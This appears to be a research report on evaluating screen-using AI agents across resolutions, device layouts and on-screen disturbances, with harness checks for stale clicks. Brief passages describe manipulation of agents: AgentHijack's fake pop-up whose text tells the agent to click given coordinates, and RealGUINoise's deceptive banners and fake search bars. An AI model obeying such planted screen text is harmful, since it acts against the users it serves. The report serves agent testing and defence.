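In tests by Cristescu and colleagues, agents lost between 25 and 56 points on simple tasks when the resolution rose from 1024×768 to 4K. People with no experience of the test applications completed 97.9% of these tasks. The researchers describe the variation across resolutions as 10–20%, which greatly understates the agents' losses.

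UiPath's agent with GPT-5 did best on simple tasks at every resolution. UiPath designed the test and has an interest in the result, so an independent rerun would be valuable. This is less of a concern when comparing UiPath's own three versions of the agent. They all find click positions in the same way, yet their success on simple tasks at 4K ranged from 39.0% to 69.1%, possibly because a stronger planner detected missed clicks and tried again.

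Four of the five agents did better on complex tasks at 1080p than at 1024×768. A larger screen shows more of a table or form at once, which saves scrolling and makes it easier to keep track of the work. But the gains come from few tasks. The percentages fit a total of 67 complex tasks better than 90, which would make the GPT-5 version's rise from 17.9% to 28.4% a net gain of seven tasks. That rise would be significant under McNemar's test if the agent gained seven tasks and lost none, but not if it gained ten and lost three.

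The losses at 4K have several possible causes. With display scaling at 1, moving from 1080p to 4K changes both element size and layout, as in the jump from A to D. Resizing the screenshot then removes detail. Under the limits for older Claude models, a 24-pixel icon ends up about 18 pixels wide at 1080p and 9 at 4K. A 4K test with scaling at 2 might have shown a much smaller loss.

### High-resolution results from 2026

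All of UI-CUBE's agents date from 2025, and grounding on large screens has improved greatly since then. *MHVF* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro with a method that crops the screenshot in stages, and GPT-6 Astra scores higher. Current agents should therefore miss tiny targets on big screens far less often than UI-CUBE's agents did. But ScreenSpot-Pro measures single clicks, and OSWorld 2.0's default screen is 1920×1080, so neither shows how often current agents finish whole tasks at 4K.

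*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about whole tasks, though at lower resolutions. Three models were given tasks in engineering software, with screenshots at 1920×1080, 60% of that size (about 1152×648) and 20% (about 384×216). The software's layout and proportions stayed the same, so only the number of pixels changed.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 all scored best at full resolution. At 60% resolution, GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its score at about 30% lower cost, while Kimi K3 lost much more of its score. When the resolution increased from 60% to full, Kimi K3 solved additional tasks and still solved all the earlier ones, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol lost nearly as many tasks as it gained.

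These offsetting changes for GPT-5.6 Sol may just be variation between runs. The model scored only 28.6 out of 100 in the main evaluation on tasks it had to carry out through the graphical interface, so the comparison rests on few successes. Engineering drawings contain finer detail than the shop's address form, so resolution may matter more for them.

*MobileExplorer* (2026) compares three screenshot resolutions on phones and finds that higher ones generally raise success rates, but its own agent did best at a moderate resolution. The right screenshot size therefore depends on the model and harness, and the shop can find it by running its 200 steps at two or three sizes. If a smaller size saves money with little net loss in accuracy, the shop should still check the steps that went from right to wrong before adopting it.

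## Measuring the effect of phone, tablet and desktop layouts

Moving from a desktop to a phone layout can change which controls are on the screen, whereas shrinking a screenshot leaves every control in place. In published tests, these layout changes cause far more trouble for small open models than for strong commercial ones. The commercial models tested all now have successors.

### What a layout change does to a task

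On the shop's wide page, a left column lists the account sections, and the saved addresses fill the rest. When the page is narrower than 768 units, the column collapses into a menu and "Save" moves out of view. The address list and the editing form, which sit side by side on the wide page, become separate screens, so the agent has to remember which address it chose.

Steps that work on the desktop layout can fail on the phone layout. For example, a shop's prompt might include an instruction to click "Addresses" in the left column, but the phone layout has no left column.

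The table counts the actions the address task takes in one plausible page design. The tablet is upright and 800 units wide, so it gets the wide layout with less room than the desktop.

| Part of the task | Desktop, 1,280 units, mouse | Tablet, 800 units, touch | Phone, 390 units, touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the menu and choose "Addresses" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Scroll to the home address | 0 | 0 | 1 |
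| Open the form | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Select the street field, select its text, type | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scroll to the postcode | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Select the postcode field, select its text, type | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Close the keyboard, scroll to "Save" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Press "Save" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check the confirmation, report completion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 16 |

Suppose an agent gets each action right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. If a task takes 10 actions on the desktop, 11 on the tablet and 16 on the phone, the agent completes it 82% of the time on the desktop, 80% on the tablet and 72% on the phone. The ten-point drop from desktop to phone comes entirely from the extra actions, since the agent's accuracy per action is the same on both.

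The step limit also affects the results. With a limit of 15, the desktop agent can waste five actions and still finish, while the phone agent fails even if it makes no mistakes. The shop should have a person find the shortest route in each layout, then set each layout's limit to the same multiple of that route's length, such as double.

### Early evidence from rearranged phones

*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 131 everyday phone tasks, such as setting an alarm, while changing the device's settings. GPT-4o completed 55.7% of the tasks on a standard phone. It completed 48.9% after the researchers moved and resized the icons, and 42.8% on a phone that also had a different wallpaper and language.

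This agent received a numbered list of the elements on the screen instead of a picture, so small errors in click position can't explain much of the loss. The agent had trouble finding things. For example, when the Wikipedia icon wasn't on the home screen, it tapped the Walmart icon instead of opening the full list of apps. In tests that changed one setting at a time, icon position had the largest effect.

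Lee and colleagues also trained agents on demonstrations from a single phone model and tested them on five devices, including a tablet. A small version of Llama-3 learned several complex tasks but couldn't do them on the tablet. Another agent, which worked from images, succeeded on 23% of attempts at one settings task after training on seven device set-ups, and on 53% after training on 35. Training on 35 set-ups also involved five times as many demonstrations, so the greater variety of set-ups may not fully explain the improvement.

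The same experiments show that worked examples can mislead an agent. Adding examples raised GPT-4o's average success rate on six hard tasks from 41% to 49%, but lowered it on a Wikipedia task from 30% to 20%. The agent often copied the last action of an example regardless of what was on its own screen. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but a team that puts desktop examples in its prompt should still check how those examples affect runs on phones.

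### The tablet test in VenusBench-Mobile

*VenusBench-Mobile* includes 20 Android tasks that each agent attempts in five variants. The original uses a 1080×2400-pixel phone screen with a light theme. The others use Chinese instructions, reworded English instructions, a dark theme, and a 2560×1600-pixel tablet screen in landscape mode.

| Agent | Original phone | Tablet | Lowest of the other three variants | Tasks passed in all five |
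|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 40% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 35% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 25% | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 15% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 15% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 10% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

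Seven of the nine agents scored lower on the tablet than on the phone, and the other two scored the same. The paper's figures for those two, and for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, don't support its conclusion that the tablet caused the largest drop for all models. GPT-5.1 did worst with Chinese instructions and Gemini 3 Pro with reworded ones.

The results for single agents are also very uncertain. With 20 tasks, each is worth five percentage points, so GPT-5.1's fall from 40% to 20% is a net loss of four tasks. Even if it lost four and gained none, McNemar's test gives p = 0.125, so chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. An agent would have to lose at least six tasks, even if it gained none, for the drop to be significant at the 5% level.

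The combined results show a clearer drop on the tablet. The agents passed 35 of 180 attempts on the original phone, between 34 and 36 on each of the other three variants, and 20 on the tablet. But all nine agents attempted the same 20 tasks, and several share a model. The two commercial entries, for example, both use UI-Venus-72B to find the click position, with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro planning each step. A few tasks that happen to be awkward on a tablet could therefore lower every agent's score. The tablet variant also changes resolution, orientation and layout at once, so the results can't show which change caused any drop.

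The numbers in the last column of the table are low partly because an agent can't pass a task in all five variants if it fails the original. Gemini 3 Pro solved seven tasks on the original phone, and it solved three of those in all five variants. GPT-5.1 solved eight on the original phone, but only one of those in all five variants. Those proportions are still low, but some of the losses would probably occur even if the agents repeated the original task five times.

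### The same route at five window sizes

A test on web pages found a much smaller effect. In *IGG*, Kim, Son and Oh (2026) built 601 tasks in imitations of 16 familiar applications, including Gmail and Google Maps. In each task, the agent has eight actions to reveal and click one element that it can't see or use at first, such as a name further down a list or an option in a closed menu.

The researchers redrew the tasks at five viewport sizes and tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, before and after extra training.

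| Layout | Viewport | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1440×900 | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Phone | 390×844 | 43.3% | 60.6% |
| Tablet | 1024×768 | 42.5% | 55.9% |
| Split screen | 720×900 | 48.0% | 59.1% |
| Zoomed | 1152×720 | 39.4% | 52.8% |

Before training, the model did equally well on the desktop and the phone. Its best and worst layouts differed by 11 tasks.

However, these scores cover only 127 of the 601 tasks. Kim and colleagues kept a task only if the target started out hidden at all five sizes and the same recorded actions reached it at each one. The recordings can identify elements by name, so they work even if an element moves, but not if the phone layout puts it behind an extra menu. The selection therefore removed tasks that require a different route in a new layout, where an agent is most likely to get lost.

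The two studies are compatible. The small model performed about equally well on the same sequence of steps across pages of different shapes, while the agents in *VenusBench-Mobile* had to complete whole tasks in apps whose tablet versions may have required different steps. Equal averages can also hide individual tasks that succeed on one layout but fail on another.

Of the 127 tasks, 103 had been used in training at 1440×900. The after-training figures in the last column therefore mainly show that behaviour learned in one layout still worked in the others. They are weak evidence of how well the agent would handle new tasks.

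### Finding controls that start out of view

*IGG*'s main results cover all 601 tasks at desktop size and show which hidden elements cause problems. Fifteen people tried a sample of 21 tasks.

| Why the agent can't click the target at first | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is further down a page or list | 15.0% | 86.2% | 93.3% |
| It is in a closed menu, tab or panel | 26.0% | 87.5% | 95.6% |
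| It looks like its neighbours until the pointer hovers over it | 22.5% | 86.5% | 100.0% |
| A pop-up covers it | 56.6% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| It becomes active after a delay | 95.7% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| It is in a carousel or ticker that moves by itself | 25.9% | 37.9% | 97.8% |
| Something that can be dragged aside covers it | 1.7% | 40.0% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 30.8% | 79.4% | 94.6% |

The first two rows matter most for the shop's phone layout. GPT-5.5 came within about eight points of people on both, while the small model failed most of the time. A company that wants to use a cheap model on customers' phones should test scrolling and menus first.

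Kim and colleagues then gave Qwen3-VL-8B different amounts of help.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8% |
| The kind of action needed, such as scrolling | 33.9% |
| A description of the procedure | 56.9% |
| The researchers reveal the target, and the model only clicks | 81.9% |

They conclude that the bottleneck is carrying out the action that reveals the target, since the model usually recognises the target once it appears. But in the third row, describing the procedure closed about half of the gap between no help and full help, so much of the difficulty lies in working out what to act on. In many failed runs, the model never tried the right action. For example, it never scrolled in 207 of the 247 failed tasks that required scrolling.

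The model also had trouble executing drags. It solved none of eight tasks that required dragging something aside, even when given a description of the procedure.

A stronger model has less to gain from having the target revealed. GPT-5.4 mini scored 72.4% without that help and 90.4% with it.

The shop could help a weak model by describing the phone layout in the prompt, for instance by explaining that "Addresses" is behind the three-line icon. The harness would then need a separate prompt for each layout, and someone would have to update these prompts after every redesign. The harness could also scroll for the model. In *IGG*, a simple rule that scrolled the middle of the page in fixed steps exposed 68.8% of the targets further down.

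Training can also teach the missing actions. Kim and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on correct runs from 479 tasks. The untrained model never dragged anything on the test tasks, so they included each drag example four times. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for revealing and clicking targets. Its accuracy on 120 held-out tasks rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. Two other small models, InternVL3.5-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, gained 19.2 and 17.5 percentage points.

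Without the extra copies of rare actions, reinforcement learning brought no improvement over the first stage, because a model that almost never drags has few successful drags to learn from. *GUI-Perturbed* found that attempts to train a model for zoomed pages failed, so teaching an agent to look for a control may be easier than making its clicks robust. The trained models still scored well below GPT-5.5.

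### The same task in different apps

Running the same task in different apps on one phone changes the layout but not the screen size. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) paired 100 Android tasks with 52 apps in ten categories, such as calendars, maps and contacts. For each task, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m., the instruction, starting state, test for success and emulated phone stay the same across apps.

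Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the apps from AndroidWorld and 27.3% in other apps of the same kind, a relative drop of 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a much higher success rate but also did worse in the other apps. It fell from 81.1% to 52.1% on tasks taken from AndroidWorld, a relative drop of 36%, and from 79.0% to 58.9% on newly written tasks, a relative drop of 25%.

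The researchers kept a combination of task and app only if a person could complete it with the same six basic actions as the agent. But some of the new apps may need more steps, and each task has the same step limit in every app. Developers may also have trained some agents on the AndroidWorld apps. The 11.4-point gap therefore combines the effects of layout, number of steps and familiarity with the apps. It probably overstates the effect of a website rearranging its own page, because the labels and data stay mostly the same.

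Tran and colleagues also gave five of the agents a list of sub-goals written by a model that had seen only the instruction. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. As in *IGG*, general advice about the task was little help to agents that couldn't find the right place to act.

Before running any agent, the shop can estimate how much its layouts differ by counting the visible links, buttons and fields on each page at each width. *TimeWarp* (2026), which recreates websites in the styles of different periods, uses a similar count. The online shop in *TimeWarp* averages 4.4 interactive elements per page in one version and 34.7 in another, while the encyclopedia varies only from 329 to 398. Pages whose count changes sharply at the breakpoint deserve the most tests.

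### Checking the page before blaming the agent

Sometimes the fault is in the page itself. For *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI tools to reproduce web pages from screenshots, then opened the results in nine combinations of device and browser. Of the 203 generated pages, 68% had a visible fault in at least one combination, compared with 40% of 60 pages written by people.

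Among the generated pages, 67.5% failed only when the device changed, and 1.0% failed only when the browser changed, so testing a page in three desktop browsers would miss nearly all the faults.

Rates for the individual tools ranged from 26% for v0, a commercial product, to 100% for GPT-5.1 when the researchers prompted it directly. Newer models may do better, and the prompts didn't ask for pages that work on phones. The researchers also excluded pages with collapsible menus, so their figures don't cover one of the most important features of a phone layout.

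The causes they found in the code would affect an agent in different ways.

| Fault in the code | Share of faulty generated pages | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to use the phone's own width | 46.0% | It sees the desktop page with tiny text and buttons |
| Items can't wrap onto a new line | 29.5% | Controls overlap or run off the side |
| Fixed widths or heights | 19.4% | Part of the page is cut off |
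| Fixed image sizes | 10.1% | Pictures look stretched |
| An element hidden on phones, with no other way to reach it | 2.2% | The task may be impossible |

In the most common fault, the phone lays the page out at desktop width and shrinks it. An agent that misses its clicks on such a page has trouble with element size, which an evaluator could mistake for a problem with phone layouts. The last fault affected only three pages, but it was the only one that no agent could overcome through the screen.

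Guo and colleagues built a detector that compares the code and screenshots from two devices in 0.127 seconds, without calling an AI model. On pages that weren't used to develop it, it caught 89% of the faulty comparisons, and 92% of its warnings were correct. It can't determine whether a menu works when someone taps it.

A person or a model can check for the rest. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) grades phone and tablet screenshots by asking whether:

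- the page fits without sideways scrolling
- the navigation is accessible
- touch targets are at least 44 pixels across
- the text is readable without zooming
- the content adapts to the viewport.

Test copies of a site need the same check. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) includes a bug report about a recreated home page viewed at 390×844. The copy stacked the desktop content and lacked the original's phone menu and several of its sections. An agent could pass every phone test on such a copy without ever opening a phone menu.

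The shop should repair faults on its own pages before testing the agent. If the agent will also use other companies' sites, the test should keep those sites' faulty pages, because the agent will encounter them in use.

### A paired test that isolates the layout

At the shop's breakpoint, narrowing the window from 768 to 767 units changes the whole layout but leaves the pixels, element sizes and mouse practically the same. Comparing the agent's performance at these two widths is therefore a very clean test of the layout's effect. Further pairs of test setups then add the other differences between a desktop and a phone one at a time. The window's height and display scaling should stay fixed throughout.

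| First condition | Second condition | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 units, mouse | 768 units, mouse | Less room in the wide layout |
| 768 units, mouse | 767 units, mouse | Wide layout to narrow layout |
| 767 units, mouse | 390 units, mouse | Less room in the narrow layout |
| 390 units, mouse | 390 units, touch | Touch gestures and on-screen keyboard |

For tablets, the shop can compare mouse and touch input at a width of 800 units. If an agent does well with a mouse but badly with touch, rearranging the page won't fix the problem.

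Forty whole tasks are too few to detect a moderate loss, so the shop should also test its 200 single steps. As in *IGG*, the agent should have a few actions to find and click each control, because the narrow layout may hide the control at first. If 30 steps go from right to wrong in the narrow layout and ten go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by ten percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

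When a step fails in the narrow layout, a tester can trace the cause in three stages.

1. Try the step by hand, using only the actions available to the agent. If it can't be done, the page is faulty or the agent lacks a necessary action.
2. Open the menu or scroll to the control, then let the agent continue. If it now succeeds, its problem was finding the control, and a description of the layout may help.
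3. If it still fails, compare the point it chose with the control's outline. A near miss suggests that the control is too small for the model. A click on a different control suggests that the model misread an icon or label, and the shop could replace the pencil with the word "Edit".

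## Testing with pop-ups, delays and overlapping windows

An agent that copes with every layout can still fail if something changes while it is working, such as when a cookie banner appears, a chat program takes the keyboard focus, or someone rotates the tablet. Such changes tend to disrupt the agent more on small screens. A dialog of 360×300 units covers about 12% of a 1280×720 window but a third of a 390×844 phone screen, where it is more likely to hide the control the agent needs.

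| Change | What can go wrong | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A banner or dialog covers a control | The click lands on the cover | A cookie banner hides "Save" |
| The page is still loading | The agent takes a half-built page for a finished one | It reports that the customer has no saved addresses |
| Another window takes the focus | Typed text goes to the wrong program | The new street name ends up in a chat message |
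| The on-screen keyboard opens | It hides the lower half of the page, and the rest may scroll | A tap meant for "Save" types a letter |
| The device rotates | Old coordinates point somewhere else | The tap misses the pencil icon |

When a 390×844 phone turns sideways, its viewport becomes 844×390. A tap meant for (195, 700) now falls outside the screen, which is easy to notice, but one meant for (195, 300) still lands on the screen and hits whatever is there in the new layout.

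### A stale click, step by step

A stale click is a click based on a screenshot that no longer matches the screen. For example, an agent could make one when confirming a new address.

1. At 0 seconds, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. It shows a "Confirm" button at (640, 520).
2. At 2.5 seconds, while the model is still working, the shop's server notices that the address resembles a saved one. The page opens a dialog about duplicates, with a "Delete" button at (640, 520).
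3. At 4 seconds, the model returns a click at (640, 520), which is correct for the screenshot it received.
4. The harness clicks, and the page deletes the address.
5. At 5 seconds, a new screenshot shows the address list with no form and no dialog. A successful confirmation would leave a similar screen, so the agent may report success.

The calibration test can't reveal this fault, because its targets never move. A model with perfect grounding would make the same mistake.

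The risk grows with the time between screenshot and click. If interruptions arrive at random, once every T seconds on average, and each of n actions has a gap of g seconds, the chance that at least one interruption falls in a gap is

1 − e^(−n × g / T)

With one interruption every two minutes and a 4-second gap before each action, the chance that at least one interruption falls in a gap is 28% for the ten-action desktop task and 41% for the 16-action phone task. Cutting the gap to 0.2 seconds lowers these chances to about 2% and 3%. Most interruptions won't put a dangerous button under the click, but in a shop with a thousand requests a day, some would.

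Batching lengthens the gap between a screenshot and the actions based on it. If a model sends three actions at once, the third relies on a screenshot taken before the first. A harness can still batch the typing within a form, but it should take a new screenshot before any click that saves or deletes something.

### Checks before and after an action

The harness can guard against stale clicks without a better model. The times below are illustrative, and the shop should measure its own.

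| Check | Added time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking the model, wait until two screenshots half a second apart match | 0.5 seconds or more | Pages that are visibly still loading | Anything that changes later |
| Just before the click, take another screenshot and compare the area around the target | 0.2 seconds | New dialogs, moved buttons, rotation | A change in the last fraction of a second |
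| Just before the click, look up the control at that point | 0.05 seconds | "Delete" where the model expected "Confirm" | Controls without useful labels |
| After the click, compare the screen with the earlier one | 0.5 seconds | Clicks that had no visible effect | Whether the change was the right one |
| After the click, ask a model whether the action worked | 4 seconds and a model call | Visible errors and unexpected pages | Results that don't show on the screen |

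If each step normally takes 5 seconds, the ten-action task takes 50 seconds. The two checks just before the click add 2.5 seconds in total, or 5%, so the shop can run them everywhere. Asking a model after every action adds 40 seconds, or 80%, compared with 4 seconds for asking only after "Save".

If a check before the click fails, the harness should cancel the click and send the model a new screenshot. It also needs a retry limit, because a carousel or a blinking cursor can make every comparison fail. Comparing only the area around the target avoids many of these false alarms, but it can miss a dialog elsewhere that blocks the whole page. Looking up which control is at the click point catches such a dialog if it places an invisible layer over the page.

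A check after the click needs to establish whether the action achieved its goal, not just whether something changed. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a two-stage method that marks the changed regions with numbered red boxes on screenshots from before and after the action. In the second stage, a model receives both images, the action and a written description of the changes, and judges whether the action achieved its goal. The model is instructed to treat the description as the absolute truth, so an error in the description will probably lead to an error in the verdict.

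### How well models read what changed

In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested whether models understand changes between desktop screenshots. People recorded themselves doing office work on Linux, and the researchers turned the recordings into 2,013 test items. The leading models in the test now all have successors.

In 1,550 of the items, the model sees the screen about a second before and a second after one action and must identify what the person did. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks and 0.95 for typing, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, but only about 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolling and 0.66 for keyboard commands. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best at naming the exact keys, but it got only 46.4% of the commands right.

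An agent checking its own work has an easier job, because it knows which action it attempted. But the test contains only clear cases, because reviewers discarded the 43% of the original 2,732 pairs in which the two images didn't establish a single action. Notifications, delays in drawing the screen and actions with identical effects can all make a pair unclear. Saving a document, for example, may change only one character in the title bar. The shop should therefore reload the address page after "Save" and read the address back, instead of relying on how the screen looked a second later.

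The other 463 items test whether a model can follow progress over a longer period. The model gets three shuffled screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart, and must put them in order. In 105 items, one screenshot comes from a different recording, as if an old window had got into the agent's history, and the model must exclude it. Guessing would score about 8%. The best result was 65.1% without an unrelated screenshot and 65.7% with one.

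Claude Opus 4.8 picked out the unrelated screenshot in 97.1% of cases, but it both did this and ordered the other two correctly in only 51.4%. When it found the unrelated screenshot, its ordering of the other two was therefore barely better than chance. A harness can avoid this problem by labelling every screenshot with a time and a step number.

### Ordinary disturbances on websites and phones

*RealGUINoise* measures how disturbances affect agents' success on whole tasks. It uses 42 kinds of disturbance, including cookie banners, slow pages, tiny text and incoming calls. Seven agent frameworks (the harness and prompts around a model) attempted 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks with and without a disturbance. Six frameworks used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8. Both models have since been replaced. Each agent had three runs per task in each condition, and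 a task counted as solved if at least one run succeeded (pass@3).

Every framework did worse with disturbances. The relative drop ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent.

| Framework | Platform | Pass@3, undisturbed | Pass@3, disturbed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3% | 17.9% | 42.9% |
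| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0% | 8.6% | 78.6% |

Relative drops make weak agents look more fragile. WebVoyager and Self-Operating Computer lost nearly the same number of percentage points, 13.4 and 14.2, but WebVoyager started from a much lower score, so its relative drop was larger. The two phone agents are easier to compare because they used the same model and had the same undisturbed score. Their harnesses must account for much of the difference between them, although 35 tasks is a small sample.

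Timing disturbances, such as slow loading and sudden redirects, caused the largest average relative drop, at 35.3%, while changes in appearance caused the smallest, at 16.0%. On phones, neither agent completed any task when a call came in or a notification banner appeared, though people can deal with either in one tap.

*RealGUINoise* reports smaller text and rotation only as part of a pooled phone result, which also covers a dark overlay and a full-screen advert. Across these four disturbances, AppAgent's pass@3 fell by 62.5% and Mobile-Agent-E's by 12.5%. The figures are consistent with a set of 20 tasks in which both agents solved eight without disturbances, while AppAgent solved three and Mobile-Agent-E seven with them. That would leave about five tasks each for rotation and text size, far too few to determine the effect of either. A team that expects customers to rotate their tablets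 has to run its own test.

Safety scores, the share of runs without a listed unsafe action or result, also fell for every framework. Claude Computer Use dropped from 98.6% to 78.6%, Mobile-Agent-E from 100% to 80.0% and AppAgent from 100% to 54.3%. Some of the disturbances, such as fake search bars and deceptive banners, are designed to mislead the agent, so these figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary cookie notice or slow page.

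### The ten-step limit and the leniency of pass@3

Each run was limited to ten steps, which probably turned some delays into failures. In one shopping task, a deceptive banner led the agent to the wrong page. The agent went back and searched for the right product, but ran out of steps before it could answer. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps, so the limit was achievable, but it left little room for detours. Frameworks also count steps differently, and in some of them one step can contain several clicks.

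If closing a banner adds two actions on the phone, the shop should raise the step limit from 32 to 36 to keep it at twice the shortest route.

Pass@3 has the opposite bias and can hide large losses. Suppose a disturbance lowers an agent's success rate on a task from 90% to 60% per run. A customer who runs the task once would be four times as likely to see it fail, but pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three runs, would fall only from 99.9% (1 − 0.1³) to 93.6% (1 − 0.4³). Pass^3, which requires all three runs to succeed, would fall from 73% to 22%.

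The grading was also lenient. The judge, GPT-5.5, had instructions to pass a run if the agent took the correct action at any point, even if it later got confused. An agent that saved the right address and then overwrote it could pass.

An agent can also behave differently and still succeed. When an agent solved a task both with and without the disturbance, the number of steps it added, dropped or changed averaged 81% of the length of the undisturbed run. Some of that difference would also appear between two undisturbed runs. Longer runs take more time and money, and they give the agent more chances to press something it shouldn't.

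### What AgentHijack's nine disturbances measure

In *AgentHijack*, Sun and colleagues applied nine disturbances to OSWorld's desktop tasks. The table shows how they created each disturbance and how it affected two open models from 2025.

| Disturbance | How the researchers created it | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Pop-up | Drew it on the screenshot | 10.3% | 15.5% |
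| Changed resolution | Resized the screenshot | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Stray marks | Drew icons on the screenshot | 23.3% | 20.4% |
| Subtitle | Drew text on the screenshot | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| Second program | Opened it at the start | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Accidental click | Clicked a random button midway | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| Minimised windows | Used a keyboard shortcut midway | 20.8% | 15.2% |
| No network | Blocked outside connections | 22.0% | 19.8% |
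| Locked screen | Locked it before the start | 10.5% | 9.4% |

The three largest losses for UI-TARS-1.5-7B involve a pop-up that exists only in the picture, so the agent can't close it, and a click on its "OK" button lands on whatever is underneath. Its default text is also an instruction to click at certain coordinates, an idea the researchers took from work on deliberate attacks. An ordinary pop-up with a working close button should do less damage, and GPT-5.5 got past nearly all of those in *IGG*.

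The resolution test resizes the screenshot while the desktop stays at 1920×1080, and the published procedure includes no step for converting clicks back to desktop coordinates. The researchers saw clicks land away from their targets, which a conversion fault would also cause. The result may therefore reflect the harness more than the model's ability to use another screen.

The locked screen asks for a password that the agent doesn't have. The researchers' own agent raised the score from 10.5% to 20.2% by reporting the fault and working in a repaired environment. Reporting the fault is useful, but the higher score measures whether an agent recognises an impossible situation.

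Accidental clicks and minimised windows are more like everyday problems, because the screen really changes and the agent can recover. Agents often attributed these changes to their own last action, or followed a menu that had opened by accident. The second model, added to watch for problems, therefore describes every change on the screen, including those the agent didn't cause.

The commercial models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed under 9% of the tasks even without disturbances, so the drop in their scores with disturbances is not very informative. Leading agents now complete most of OSWorld's tasks, but someone would have to rerun the tests with disturbances to find out how many these agents would still complete.

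### Stacked windows

Customers on computers often have several windows open, and one may cover part of the shop's page. In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) measured how this affects grounding in five small open models. They arranged screenshots of real windows on an artificial 2560×1440 desktop, which let them control the number of windows and how much of the target stayed visible.

The number of open windows had little effect on accuracy. The three best models still found a fully visible target 70% to 80% of the time with 12 windows open. Covering part of the target lowered accuracy much more. With only two windows open, the same models' accuracy fell from over 75% when the whole target was visible to under 20% when only 30% to 50% of it was. They often chose a similar control that was fully visible instead.

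The researchers also built five difficulty levels that combine these factors with lookalike controls. The table shows how InfiGUI-G1-7B, the best model at the middle levels, performed on the four hardest.

| Open windows | Visible share of target | Accuracy | Targets confirmed clickable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 99.4% |
| 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 98.0% |
| 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 92.4% |
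| 10–15 | 30–50% | About 10% | 83.0% |

The last column comes from a check of the test items. At the hardest level, about one target in six wasn't clickable, so no model could have scored 100%. But this explains only a small part of the loss.

The benchmark is easier than a real desktop in one way, because its formula counts a click as correct anywhere inside the target's outline, even where another window covers it. In real use, that click would go to the covering window. The benchmark is also harder than real use because it consists of still images, so an agent can't bring the right window to the front. The shop's harness could do this before every task, which takes one action, and then test whether the agent notices if another window covers the page partway through the task.

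### Adding a disturbance to one's own test

A task disturbed by pop-ups, delays or overlapping windows is useful only if a capable user could still complete it. The instruction, starting data and success condition should stay the same, so that the disturbed and undisturbed runs form a paired test.

1. Choose disturbances that customers meet, such as a cookie banner, a three-second delay, a session reminder, an opening keyboard and a rotation. Support tickets and session recordings can supply them.
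2. Build each one into the test page or device instead of painting it on the screenshot. Its buttons have to work, and closing it has to restore the page.
3. Trigger it by an event, not by the clock. To test for stale clicks, the page opens a dialog right after the harness has captured the screenshot with "Confirm" on it. A timer would miss the gap in some runs and make fast models look safer than they are under the same conditions.
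4. Leave a way to finish. A delay must end before the time limit, and a covered control must be reachable by scrolling, closing or moving something. In a still-image test, enough of the control has to stay visible. Zhao and colleagues set the minimum at 30%, because below that people began to disagree about what the target was.
5. Log when the disturbance appeared, when the agent's next screenshot was due and where the next click landed. Without these times, a tester can't distinguish a stale click from bad grounding.

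For the stale-click test, the "Delete" button should belong to a test account and only record the press. The harness can then run the test hundreds of times, with and without the check before the click. If the check works, recorded presses should fall almost to zero.

With five disturbances, 40 tasks, five runs and two widths, the test takes 2,000 disturbed runs and 400 undisturbed ones. The shop can lower the cost by starting with the tasks that save or delete something.

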